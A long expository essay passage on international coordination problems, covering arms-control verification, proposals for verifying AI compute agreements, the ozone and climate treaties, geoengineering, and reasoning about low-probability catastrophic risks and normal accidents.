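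Iraq is their clearest case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, although it planned to revive them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured Washington, and this contributed to the invasion of 2003. Between the world wars, Britain similarly resisted inspections that might have shown how weak its forces were, and France wouldn't accept general arms limits without inspections.

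Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races they studied, including the Cold War, accounted for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This figure shows how widespread the problem is, but not how much of the spending it caused. Their evidence also relies on what policymakers said at the time, and an official who disliked a treaty for other reasons could easily have cited the risk of espionage instead.

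### Distinguishability and integration

Almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology, so dual use alone can't explain why states have limited missiles but not cyber weapons. Vaynman and Volpe attribute the difference to two structural properties in *Dual Use Deception* (2023).

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. It is high if the military version differs in appearance, manufacture and deployment, and if converting the civilian version takes a long time. When distinguishability is low, a state can cheat by passing off military use as civilian, so its rivals need more intelligence or more intrusive inspections.

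Integration is how deeply a technology is embedded in the armed forces and the civilian economy. It is high if the technology has many uses and is cheap enough to spread. When integration is high, inspectors can learn more than whether a state is complying with the agreement. Suppose two states ban armed drones, and inspectors visit a civilian drone factory to check that it isn't making them. They might also discover weak points in other military drones, how many the country could build in wartime, and trade secrets about power systems.

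The table shows the four combinations, with the number of cases in which states reached some agreement.

| | Easy to distinguish | Hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| **Low integration** | Few obstacles: long-range missiles since 1970 (2 of 2 cases) | More monitoring needed, but states can tolerate it: nuclear technology (3 of 6) |
| **High integration** | Inspections are risky, but states can mostly do without them: warships (16 of 16) | "Dead zone", where states need inspections they can't accept: anti-satellite weapons (1 of 5) |

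**Long-range missiles** were at first hard to distinguish from space rockets. When the superpowers discussed a freeze in 1964, Soviet nuclear missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. The Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had become larger and still took off from well-known sites above ground. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed to limit missiles in the SALT treaties.

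Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart because the same enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or material for a bomb. But the technology has few uses and is usually kept separate from everything else. In 1967, West German officials worried that inspectors sent by the Soviets would steal nuclear industrial secrets, but they mentioned no risk to the rest of their armed forces. They also thought inspections would help them by showing Moscow that they weren't building a bomb.

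Navies use ships for many purposes, but a battleship has heavy armour and large guns that a merchant ship lacks. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 therefore limited warships without inspections, which could have revealed a great deal about a shipyard. Each side relied on its own intelligence instead. When states did need inspectors for other conventional weapons, they restricted their access, as in the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which limited when and where inspectors could go.

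Limits on space weapons, unlike limits on missiles, became harder to check over time. In the 1960s, American intelligence could tell Soviet scientific satellites from orbiting weapons, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for verification. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed. The Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, which Washington regarded as civilian. Inspections might have settled such questions, but they would have revealed information about satellites on which armed forces and businesses had come to depend, and a 1984 report by the Reagan administration judged that risk unacceptable.

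### How well the evidence supports the theory

Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 weapons technologies, which they split into 29 cases because some changed category over time. They compiled the list from earlier lists of technologies, the texts of arms control agreements from 1816 to 2010, and histories of failed negotiations. Under the codebook in their online appendix, researchers rate distinguishability as high or low, rate military and civilian integration separately, and then look for signs that detection or disclosure problems affected the negotiations. By their own assessment, 23 cases strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral.

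These figures probably overstate its success. Vaynman and Volpe judged both the technology and the outcome, and they already knew the outcome when deciding at what point a technology had changed category. They count motor vehicles as strong support because no agreement exists, yet their table lists no attempt to negotiate one. They sensibly treat three of the sixteen warship agreements as neutral because these were imposed on defeated countries.

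The comparison between missiles and satellites is more convincing than the totals. In June 1979 the same two governments signed a treaty on missiles while their talks on anti-satellite weapons were making no progress, so hostility between them can't be the whole explanation. The cause is still uncertain. Coe and Vaynman attribute the missile agreement to better monitoring by each side, while Vaynman and Volpe think the missiles themselves had become easier to recognise. Both changes made inspections less necessary, and they happened at about the same time.

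Vaynman and Volpe argue that technology makes some agreements harder than others, all else being equal, but they say explicitly that it does not determine whether states cooperate. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026, as Fujimoto and Benz (2026) note in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. It expired even though missiles had not become any harder to tell from space rockets. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that political upheaval at home, such as a change of leader, can make rivals more willing to sign agreements and also affects how intrusive the inspections are.

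Powerful states can also force another state to accept inspections. After the First World War, the Allies could inspect some 7,000 German factories because Germany had lost. But they struggled to tell machinery for weapons from ordinary machinery, and one firm made artillery under cover of railway work. Forcing a state to admit inspectors solves the problem of disclosure, at least for the victors, but doesn't make violations easier to recognise.

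### Why biology has no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no standing verification regime. On 7 December 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told a working group of its members that the convention provides no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

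Nuclear inspectors can account for material in kilograms at a limited number of plants. Biologists can grow a large stock of a microbe from a sample too small to see, so inspectors have no comparable quantity to track. Fermenters can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and they are now common around the world. Visiting enough sites would be expensive, and many of them contain valuable commercial secrets.

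The negotiators left verification out of the 1972 text for a political reason: the Soviet Union would not accept inspections on its territory. The United States had already given up its own biological weapons, saw little military use for them and assumed that the Soviets had few reasons to cheat. This was a serious misjudgement, because the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme, which included the Vector facility, where virologists had to learn weapons work. If the United States had understood Soviet intentions better, it might never have accepted such a weak treaty.

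In 1995, governments began negotiating a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that would have added declarations and visits, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Daley lists disputes over commercial confidentiality, research on defences against biological weapons, and export controls among the reasons for the failure. The biotechnology industry opposed inspections, and governments worried that access to defensive research could help an attacker. The technology made these political disputes harder to settle, because inspectors would have needed to enter the places that companies and defence laboratories wanted to protect.

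The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 shows that this outcome wasn't inevitable. Military and civilian uses of chemicals are also hard to tell apart, and chemicals have a niche role as weapons but are widely used in the civilian economy, so Vaynman and Volpe give chemical and modern biological technology the same ratings. Yet chemical companies accepted intrusive inspections. Their industry was older, was already heavily regulated and had fewer secrets worth stealing.

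Vaynman and Volpe put chemicals in the category where inspections are tolerable, and modern biology in the dead zone. This is a reasonable account of what happened, but it would have been hard to derive from the ratings alone. They assume that governments care most about military secrets, which would make inspections tolerable for both technologies, so they have to explain the difference by how much each industry had to hide and how hard it lobbied.

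### What a training cluster reveals

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone, because military and civilian systems will probably look alike and AI will be part of so many weapons and products that states won't let rivals examine it. They suggest limiting what states do with AI instead of which systems they possess, but then others can respond to a violation only after the harm is done. That may be tolerable for a small border incident, but not for an AI system that its developers can no longer control.

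The forecast extends the theory beyond its evidence. The dataset leaves out computers and semiconductors because they aren't weapons in themselves. The appendix quickly rates both as low in distinguishability and high in integration, but it warns that states have had little reason to limit such technologies, so the absence of treaties is weak evidence about whether limits could be verified.

The size and electricity use of a large AI training cluster make it hard to hide, and chip sales leave records, but nobody can reliably tell from outside what the chips are doing. The same cluster may train a new model, answer customers' questions, analyse intelligence or support a weapons programme. Even an inspector on site couldn't tell from the hardware alone how many operations went into training one model, whether the owner had split the training among several sites, or what the finished model could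 do.

How hard an agreement is to verify therefore depends on what it limits. A limit on the number of chips or large data centres would resemble the naval treaties, in which states counted large objects without needing to know what they were for. A rule that allows medical research but bans training military AI on the same chips would be far harder to verify. Limits on training compute are in between, because inspectors would need records of how the owner used the chips, but not necessarily the model or its data.

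Those records can still reveal a lot. Daley imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size. To check the declarations, monitors might examine chip inventories, network traffic and how busy the machines are. From this data they could work out how fast a country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and how a leading company trains its models. AI also makes it easier to draw such conclusions from harmless-looking data, including data collected years earlier. A state that fears this will share less, which leaves its rival less certain and more likely to ask for further access. Better monitoring technology can therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

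The solution is to give inspectors the answer they need and no other information. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors had to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how the inspectors used a device that measured the warheads' neutron emissions, which differed between the two missiles. AI has no equivalent measurement that experts on both sides would accept as proof that a system is safe.

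### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two parts. Inspectors must check that the declared uses of AI chips follow the rules, and that nobody is using large numbers of chips without declaring them. The second part includes both unexplained activity at known data centres and data centres that nobody has reported. The paper covers projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and describes six largely independent ways to check them.

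| Method | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Most detailed view of what the chips do | Unsolved security problems; owners may have to replace existing chips |
| Devices that read the data passing between chips | Operators could add them to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned equipment around the chips |
| Sensors, such as power meters | Operators could add them to existing chips | Unsolved technical problems; analysis needs computers that both sides trust |
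| Whistleblower programmes | Could start soon | Fail if the few people who know stay loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Simple and familiar from other treaties | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | A state can act alone | Hard for others to confirm |

The sensors could help inspectors check what an operator reports about its computing. The operator declares which programs it ran, and inspectors repeat a small part of the work on a trusted computer to confirm the declaration. They then compare the computing power that the declared work should have used with the total suggested by power measurements. A large gap would point to hidden work. But an operator might deliberately waste computing power or design data that passes the spot checks, and Baker and colleagues list detecting such tricks among the unsolved problems. They expect that operators will be able to evade the technical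 methods until researchers make substantial progress, while methods that rely on people could offer some assurance sooner.

Ordinary inspections are also possible now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds no technical obstacle to periodic visits to data centres, but these take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding audits, meant to catch an owner who actively deceives inspectors, aren't feasible yet.

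Other proposals address parts of the problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) separates the tasks of locating chips, ruling out a large training run and confirming safety test results, so states could start by locating chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a fingerprint of all data that enters or leaves a cluster, without requiring rivals to trust the same processor. This method doesn't cover undeclared chips or determine whether a declared program is allowed. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) extends verification from training to research, which is likely to be harder to verify because a useful experiment can be far smaller than a full training run.

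These proposals are much further along on engineering than on politics. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to track chips and enforce limits on them, considers only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or sovereignty problems, and it leaves out consumer graphics cards. Even with perfect instruments, Washington and Beijing would have to decide how much remaining doubt to accept, and opponents of a treaty can always describe one more way to cheat. Daley recommends that experts from both sides test the methods together before negotiating positions harden. Seismologists did this for two decades before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, though AI negotiators are unlikely to have that long.

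Verification also has to be fast. If inspectors discover a forbidden model after its developer has trained and copied it, the other side can do little. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one six months ahead, in which the number of chips keeps growing. If the country behind secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it resumed after two years, it would need only 5.7 months, because it would have many more chips. The leader would then need closer and more expensive monitoring to have time to respond.

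In Gan's example, monitoring becomes too expensive to be worth it after about 19 months. Halving its cost extends this to about 32 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. The numbers are illustrative and cover only the resources spent on monitoring. Accounting for the secrets that inspections expose would presumably shorten the time further. The deadline comes from the growing stock of chips, so a pause that also stopped new installations could largely remove it. Companies would lose a lot of business, but inspectors would have something they could count.

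## When many small harms add up

In a Type-2b vulnerability, the damage comes from a great many people who each gain by adding a little to it. Bostrom's example is "worse global warming". There is no single source for an inspector to find, as there is when one hidden factory breaks an arms treaty.

In his scenario, the climate reacts several times more strongly to greenhouse gases, so temperatures rise by 15 or 20 °C instead of about 3. Fossil fuels might also have been more plentiful, and clean energy harder to develop. The gases could build up for a long time with little visible effect before temperatures shot up. Drivers and factory owners in this world burn fuel for the same reasons people do now, with no wish to destroy anything.

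Suppose burning some fuel saves a person $300 and does $3,000 of damage, spread evenly over eight billion people. That person's share of the damage is far less than a cent, so they gain by burning the fuel. If everyone does it, each person gains $300 and loses $3,000. A government has more reason than any one person to prevent this, because it counts the harm to all its citizens. But that harm exceeds the $300 saved only if its citizens bear more than a tenth of the damage. If they bear 5 per cent, they lose $150 in total for every $300 saved.

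### How little it takes to tempt half the world

Bostrom imagines that almost anyone can do something that saves them a fraction of their yearly income, and that civilisation is devastated if half the world's population does it. If the saving is zero, hardly anybody will bother. He guesses that a saving of less than 1 per cent could tempt half of humanity. For someone who earns $20,000, that is less than $200 a year.

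His evidence is how little most people give to global charities. He admits that the comparison is imperfect, because people may sacrifice more to avoid causing harm than to relieve harm they didn't cause. But people also know that one refusal among billions will change nothing, which makes it easier to give in.

If people became twice as altruistic, so that it took a saving of 2 per cent of income rather than 1 to tempt half of them into a harmful act, this would prevent devastation only where the act saves between 1 and 2 per cent. Most people would already have refused a smaller saving, and most would still accept a larger one. If, for illustration, the saving could be anything from 0.1 to 100 per cent of income, with each tenfold range equally likely, doubling altruism would cut the chance of devastation from 67 to 57 per cent.

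A tax can do much more, because it reduces the gain. If the act saves 5 per cent of income and the government charges 4.5 per cent for it, the gain falls to 0.5 per cent, which is below the threshold even without extra altruism. More altruism could still help indirectly. People who would not give up 5 per cent of their income on their own might vote for a tax that applies to everyone, and Bostrom notes that a slightly kinder population might support stronger institutions.

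### How efforts combine

Governments also have to decide whether to contribute, and how much they need one another depends on how their efforts combine. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good, which benefits people whether or not they contributed to it, is the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the amount can also equal the smallest contribution or the largest. Carnegie Council's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) presents the economist Scott Barrett's work on such problems, with examples including climate change, polio and asteroids.

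Suppose that countries A, B and C contribute 2, 5 and 8 units of effort.

| Rule | Example | Protection | Whose extra unit would raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort (the sum) | Cutting emissions | 15 | Anyone's |
| Weakest link (the minimum) | Eradicating a disease | 2 | Only A's |
| Best shot (the maximum) | Deflecting an asteroid | 8 | Only C's |

If C has three more units to spend, the best use of them also depends on the rule. For emissions, protection rises to 18 wherever C spends them. For a disease, C should give all three to A, which raises protection from 2 to 5. For an asteroid, C should spend all three itself, which raises protection to 11.

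Every country benefits when others cut emissions, and is tempted to leave the work to them. Countries can't leave disease eradication to each other, because the virus can spread again from wherever it survives. The last natural case of smallpox was in Somalia in 1977, and until then every other country had to keep up its defences. The usual obstacle is a poor or war-torn country that can't do its part, so richer countries have a selfish reason to pay for vaccination there.

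Asteroid defence needs only one capable country. In 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it. A similar mission against a dangerous asteroid would protect everyone, so other countries would have little reason to contribute. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found that people behaved much as theory predicts. They free rode least under the weakest-link rule, where the smallest contribution determines everyone's benefit, and most under best shot, where the largest does. But free riding does less damage under best shot, since a second, smaller effort would add nothing. The danger is that two capable countries each wait for the other to pay.

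### Why the ozone treaty worked

Bostrom concedes that carbon dioxide could hardly have been as dangerous as his scenario requires. Its concentration was about ten times higher in the Cambrian period, so if the climate had been that sensitive to it, complex life might never have evolved. He suggests chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as a more plausible example. Manufacturers used these gases in refrigerators, spray cans and foams. They are very strong greenhouse gases and also destroy the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet radiation. If industry had needed far more of them, and their effect on the climate had been large but delayed, they could have caused a similar disaster.

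In 1987, governments agreed to cut CFCs under the Montreal Protocol. This was a total-effort problem, since a tonne of CFCs does the same damage wherever it is released, but several features made it unusually easy to address. Probably no more than a few dozen companies made CFCs, and the American firm DuPont alone supplied about a quarter of the world market. Governments could therefore regulate the producers rather than everyone who owned a refrigerator.

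Substitutes were also affordable. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it more than $3 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. On those figures, the cuts would have been worthwhile for the United States even if it had acted alone. Sunstein recounts that the Senate approved the treaty unanimously.

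Smaller and poorer countries had weaker reasons to join, so the treaty gave them two more. It banned trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and rich members later paid poorer ones to switch. Barrett's *International Cooperation and the International Commons* describes these payments as a second cooperation problem, because rich countries now had to make one another pay. No world authority can force a state to join or obey a treaty, so states have to gain more by joining than by staying out.

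A simple model shows how a trade ban can achieve this. Suppose there are 100 identical countries, joining costs each of them c, and members refuse to trade with outsiders. Each broken trading link costs both sides t. If m of the other 99 countries have joined, a country that joins loses its trade with the remaining 99 − m, while one that stays out loses its trade with the m members. Joining is better when

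t × m > c + t × (99 − m)

If t is $0.1 billion and c is $3 billion, a country should join once at least 65 others have. With fewer members it does better outside, so the treaty could fail even though everyone would join if enough others did. This makes joining a coordination game, in which each country wants to do what most others do. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, find that creating such a game is the best that linking trade to a public good can achieve. Negotiators can reduce the risk of failure by having a treaty take effect only after enough countries ratify it. The Montreal Protocol required ratification by at least eleven countries that together used two thirds of the world's CFCs.

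Every country eventually joined the Montreal Protocol. Levels of ozone-depleting chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and have since fallen about a third of the way back to where they were before the ozone hole appeared, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The most recent full assessment, from 2022, projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica.

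The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a much poorer measure of success. The 2025 hole was one of the smallest in decades, and at its worst the missing ozone weighed over a quarter less than the 1990–2010 average, according to the UN's weather agency (WMO, 2026). A year later, unusually strong polar winds produced the seventh-largest hole in 48 years of monitoring. It covered 25 million square kilometres on average, and could have been about 3.5 million larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their peak, according to the American agency that helps to monitor it (NOAA, 2026). The treaty's effect is therefore real, but smaller than the weather's effect from one year to the next.

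The treaty also needed later changes. Industry replaced CFCs first with HCFCs, which governments then phased out too, and then with HFCs, which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. A 2016 amendment, which has 164 parties according to WMO, cuts HFCs and should avoid up to 0.5 °C of warming by 2100. The treaty still lets factories use some of the old chemicals as raw materials for other products. More of these leak into the air than scientists expected, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). According to research reported in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), such leaks and space debris could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade.

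### Why fossil fuels are harder

The same plan would work much less well for fossil fuels because c, the cost of joining, is much larger. Power stations, vehicles, farms and steelworks all emit greenhouse gases, and much of this equipment lasts for decades. In the model, if joining costs $12 billion instead of $3 billion, a country stays out even when all 99 others have joined, because losing all its trade would cost it only $9.9 billion.

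A larger penalty creates other problems. A government can stop a shipment of CFCs at the border without much effect on the rest of its trade. But almost all goods take fossil fuels to make or move, so a comparable ban would cover most goods and hurt the countries that imposed it. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, therefore doubts that strong trade restrictions would be credible or that countries would accept them as legitimate.

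The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set emission limits for rich countries, did little to solve this. Barrett argues that its negotiators made a mistake by concentrating on targets and timetables and neglecting how to enforce the limits and get countries to take part. The United States never ratified the treaty. President George W. Bush said it would seriously harm the American economy and cited a 95–0 Senate vote as proof of a consensus against it. Canada withdrew in 2011 without any penalty.

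Sunstein (2008), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, concludes that the United States accepted the Montreal Protocol and rejected the Kyoto Protocol because of their perceived costs and benefits. In a comment on the article, Daniel Magraw objects that this understates the differences between the two problems and relies too much on cost-benefit analysis. Sunstein's explanation fits the American decisions well, but it can't be complete, since many other governments ratified Kyoto. It also makes the outcome look more fixed than it is, because costs change. The price of solar panels fell by about 90 per cent in the 2010s, and every such fall lowers c, which makes a modest trade penalty more effective.

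Barrett suggests splitting the climate problem into separate but linked agreements for individual gases. The 2016 amendment on HFCs did this for a group of gases with relatively few producers and some available substitutes. Carbon dioxide is much harder to split off, but governments can start with particular products. Since January 2026, the European Union has charged for the emissions from making certain imports, including steel and cement. The charge protects European producers who pay for their own emissions and gives exporting countries a reason to tax emissions themselves and keep the revenue.

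### When one country can act for everyone

Solar geoengineering, by contrast, may be too easy for one state to carry out alone. The best-known proposal would have aircraft spread reflective particles in the stratosphere to imitate a large volcanic eruption. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 cooled the planet by about half a degree for a year or two. Published cost estimates for a modest programme range from a few billion to tens of billions of dollars a year, which many governments could afford.

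Geoengineering resembles asteroid defence in that a single country's effort could be enough, but everyone wants the asteroid to miss, whereas countries may want different amounts of cooling. Suppose three countries would like 0, 0.5 and 1 °C. If each can add particles and none can remove them, all three end up with 1 °C. The cooling could also change rainfall, and the particles might damage the ozone layer, a possibility that NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) covers. Unlike agreements on emissions, which try to get reluctant countries to do more, an agreement on geoengineering would mainly have to stop an eager country from doing too much and settle who decides.

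Geoengineering could reduce one vulnerability and create another. Bostrom thinks worse global warming might threaten civilisation only if geoengineering were impossible. But he also warns against developing forms of it that would let a single individual drastically change the climate, which could turn a Type-2b problem into a Type-1 problem. Current proposals need fleets of aircraft, which other countries would notice. However, a small American start-up has released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide in Mexico without permission. The quantity was far too small to affect the climate, and the Mexican government announced a ban in January 2023.

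### Charging polluters without watching everyone

Preventing a Type-1 attack may require enough surveillance for the police to stop every attempt in time. Bostrom argues that such surveillance is unnecessary in his "worse global warming" scenario because dangerous levels of gas take years to build up. Governments can hold polluters accountable afterwards, and it does little harm if a few escape, since a regulator that misses 2 per cent of emissions still deals with the other 98 per cent.

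In 2018, for example, scientists reported that a CFC banned under the ozone treaty was disappearing from the air more slowly than it should have been. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped them trace much of the new pollution to eastern China. The Chinese government tightened enforcement, and global emissions fell sharply within about two years. Because the gas stays in the air for decades, scientists could detect the new emissions without watching every foam factory in the world.

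A government can also rely on records for carbon dioxide, by taxing coal, oil and gas when companies extract or import them, since the carbon in a fuel determines how much carbon dioxide it will release when burned. Drivers then pay through the price of petrol, and no one has to record their journeys. Suing polluters for the eventual damage would be much harder, because nobody can trace a particular flood to one company's emissions and the company may no longer exist when the damage occurs. If the harm comes long after the pollution, as in Bostrom's scenario of a sudden rise in temperature, it is much safer to charge for each tonne at the time.

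Closer monitoring makes sense if the harmful acts are hard to observe and leave no lasting trace. Bostrom's example is a growing "runaway mob" that kills anyone who refuses to join. But even perfect monitoring at home would not solve the climate problem, because a state that can enforce any environmental law may still prefer to let other countries cut emissions.

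## Hidden dangers and accidents that cannot be undone

Companies began selling CFCs around 1930 as a safe replacement for refrigerants that could poison people or catch fire. In 1974, more than forty years later, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would damage the ozone layer. The harm was unintended and built up slowly enough for governments to act. In a Type-0 vulnerability, a hidden danger devastates civilisation by accident, perhaps before anyone has time to act.

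Bostrom adds that the disaster must come from bad luck, not from a failure to coordinate. The people in charge would go ahead even if they all cooperated, because they would wrongly believe that the benefits outweighed the harms. A treaty would not help, since nobody would have noticed the danger. A treaty could help when a wartime government knowingly accepts a small risk of catastrophe for fear of a rival, because it could remove the government's reason to hurry.

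His example is strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might turn ordinary atoms into more of itself. In his scenario, a physics experiment produces some and it consumes the planet. Physicists who have analyzed this consider the chance negligible. If it did happen, their analysis most likely contained a hidden mistake.

### Two nuclear calculations

In 1942 Edward Teller realised that a nuclear explosion would be hotter than anything in the Earth's history, and might start a fusion reaction that spread through the air or the oceans. Robert Oppenheimer told his superior and ordered further calculations, which indicated that no such reaction would occur. The first nuclear test, in July 1945, confirmed this. The reaction can spread only if it heats the surrounding air faster than the heat escapes. In a 1946 report, Teller and two colleagues found that the air would always lose energy faster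 than the reactions could supply it. They added that their argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis, so further work was highly desirable.

Another calculation failed on 1 March 1954, when the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands in the Castle Bravo test. The designers expected a yield of 6 megatons, with a possible range of 4 to 8, but the actual yield was 15. The bomb contained two forms of lithium, and they had assumed that only lithium-6 would contribute to the explosion. Lithium-7 contributed even more. Fallout poisoned people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

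The range of 4 to 8 megatons covered uncertainty about the reactions the designers had included, but not the possibility that they had left one out. Bostrom considers it lucky that the mistake was in this calculation and not in the one about the atmosphere. The comparison is a little unfair to the earlier work, because physicists can make pessimistic assumptions throughout when they only have to show that a fire can't spread, but not when they have to predict a yield. Pessimistic assumptions still don't protect against an overlooked reaction, though.

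### How much to trust a tiny number

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. As Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg argued in *Probing the Improbable* (2008), this is only the chance of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe, A a sound argument and ¬A a flawed one. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the total is

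(10^-9 × 0.999) + (10^-3 × 10^-3) ≈ 1.001 × 10^-6

or just over one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Nearly all of the risk comes from the second term. A more reassuring calculation would therefore barely help: if the report had arrived at one in a trillion, the total would still be about one in a million. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a physicist's spoken estimate of less than 10^-40 for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. The chance of a mistake somewhere in the reasoning is vastly greater than that.

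The weak point of the method is P(X | ¬A), the risk if the argument is flawed, because people usually have to guess it.

| Assumed risk if the argument is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | about 2 in a billion |

There is better evidence about how often arguments are flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinised as closely as those in leading journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get doses wrong about 1 or 2 per cent of the time, although patients' lives can depend on the calculation.

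Physicists made a mistake of this kind in the safety case for a collider at Brookhaven, in New York State. They argued partly that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. One influential analysis put the risk from strange matter below 2 in a billion per year. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. They corrected for this and still got a risk of less than one in a trillion per year.

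This flaw turned out to be harmless, and most of the ways a theory can be wrong would not destroy the planet. That is a reason to set P(X | ¬A), the risk of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed, low, but it doesn't determine how low. Ord and colleagues calculate that this risk had to be below 0.15 per cent for the Geneva collider, if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths out of 6.5 billion people and the safety argument had a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed. They thought that a figure this low needed its own argument, which nobody had supplied.

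Adding a second, independent argument for safety reduces the risk of error far more than making the first calculation more precise. If two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The safety analysis for the Geneva particle collider used three arguments. Established physics implies that tiny black holes would evaporate. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made charged ones that stopped inside the Earth, which has survived. If they were both stable and neutral, they would have destroyed dense stars long ago, unless they grew too slowly to matter. However, such arguments often share assumptions. If a flaw in one argument means there is a 10 per cent chance of a flaw in a second, the chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000, a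 hundred times higher than if the flaws were unrelated.

Critics worry that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do this, so not dropping it is just as likely to be fatal and the two risks cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers the same worry in the case of AI and answers that the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. The pencil reply works less well where someone can describe a mechanism but has no evidence for it. In those cases it makes sense to ask what we would lose by being cautious, and to examine a claim more closely before giving up something valuable.

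### Accidents in complicated systems

Some accidents happen even though engineers understand every part of a machine. The sociologist Charles Perrow studied them in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. He blamed interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that failures can combine in ways that designers did not foresee and operators can't understand at the time. Tight coupling means that each step quickly triggers the next, with little slack to stop or improvise.

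A system with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs of parts and 161,700 groups of three, so nobody can test every combination of failures. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel indicated only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve, so the valve appeared to have closed. The operators thought there was too much water in the reactor, so they cut the emergency water supply.

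A university is complex but loosely coupled, so its staff usually have time to resolve problems. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, so its operators can rehearse what to do. When a system is both complex and tightly coupled, its staff need freedom to investigate unfamiliar problems, but the lack of time also requires them to follow a drilled procedure immediately. Perrow thought no organisation could do both well. Adding safety devices may not help, since each is another part that can fail or mislead the staff. He concluded that society should give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

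Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, replied by studying organisations that ran hazardous systems with remarkably few serious accidents, such as air traffic control and American aircraft carriers. They found that these "high-reliability organisations" did manage both. A carrier has a strict hierarchy, but a junior sailor who sees a problem while aircraft are landing can stop the operation. Crews train constantly, check one another's work and reward people who admit mistakes.

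The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. There had never been an accidental nuclear explosion, which seemed to favour the optimists, but he found a long series of near misses. For example, the air force kept a bomber circling over an early-warning radar station in Greenland, to help confirm whether a sudden loss of contact with the station meant an attack. In 1968 one of these bombers crashed nearby with four hydrogen bombs on board. A nuclear explosion that destroyed the station could have looked like the attack the bomber was there to help detect.

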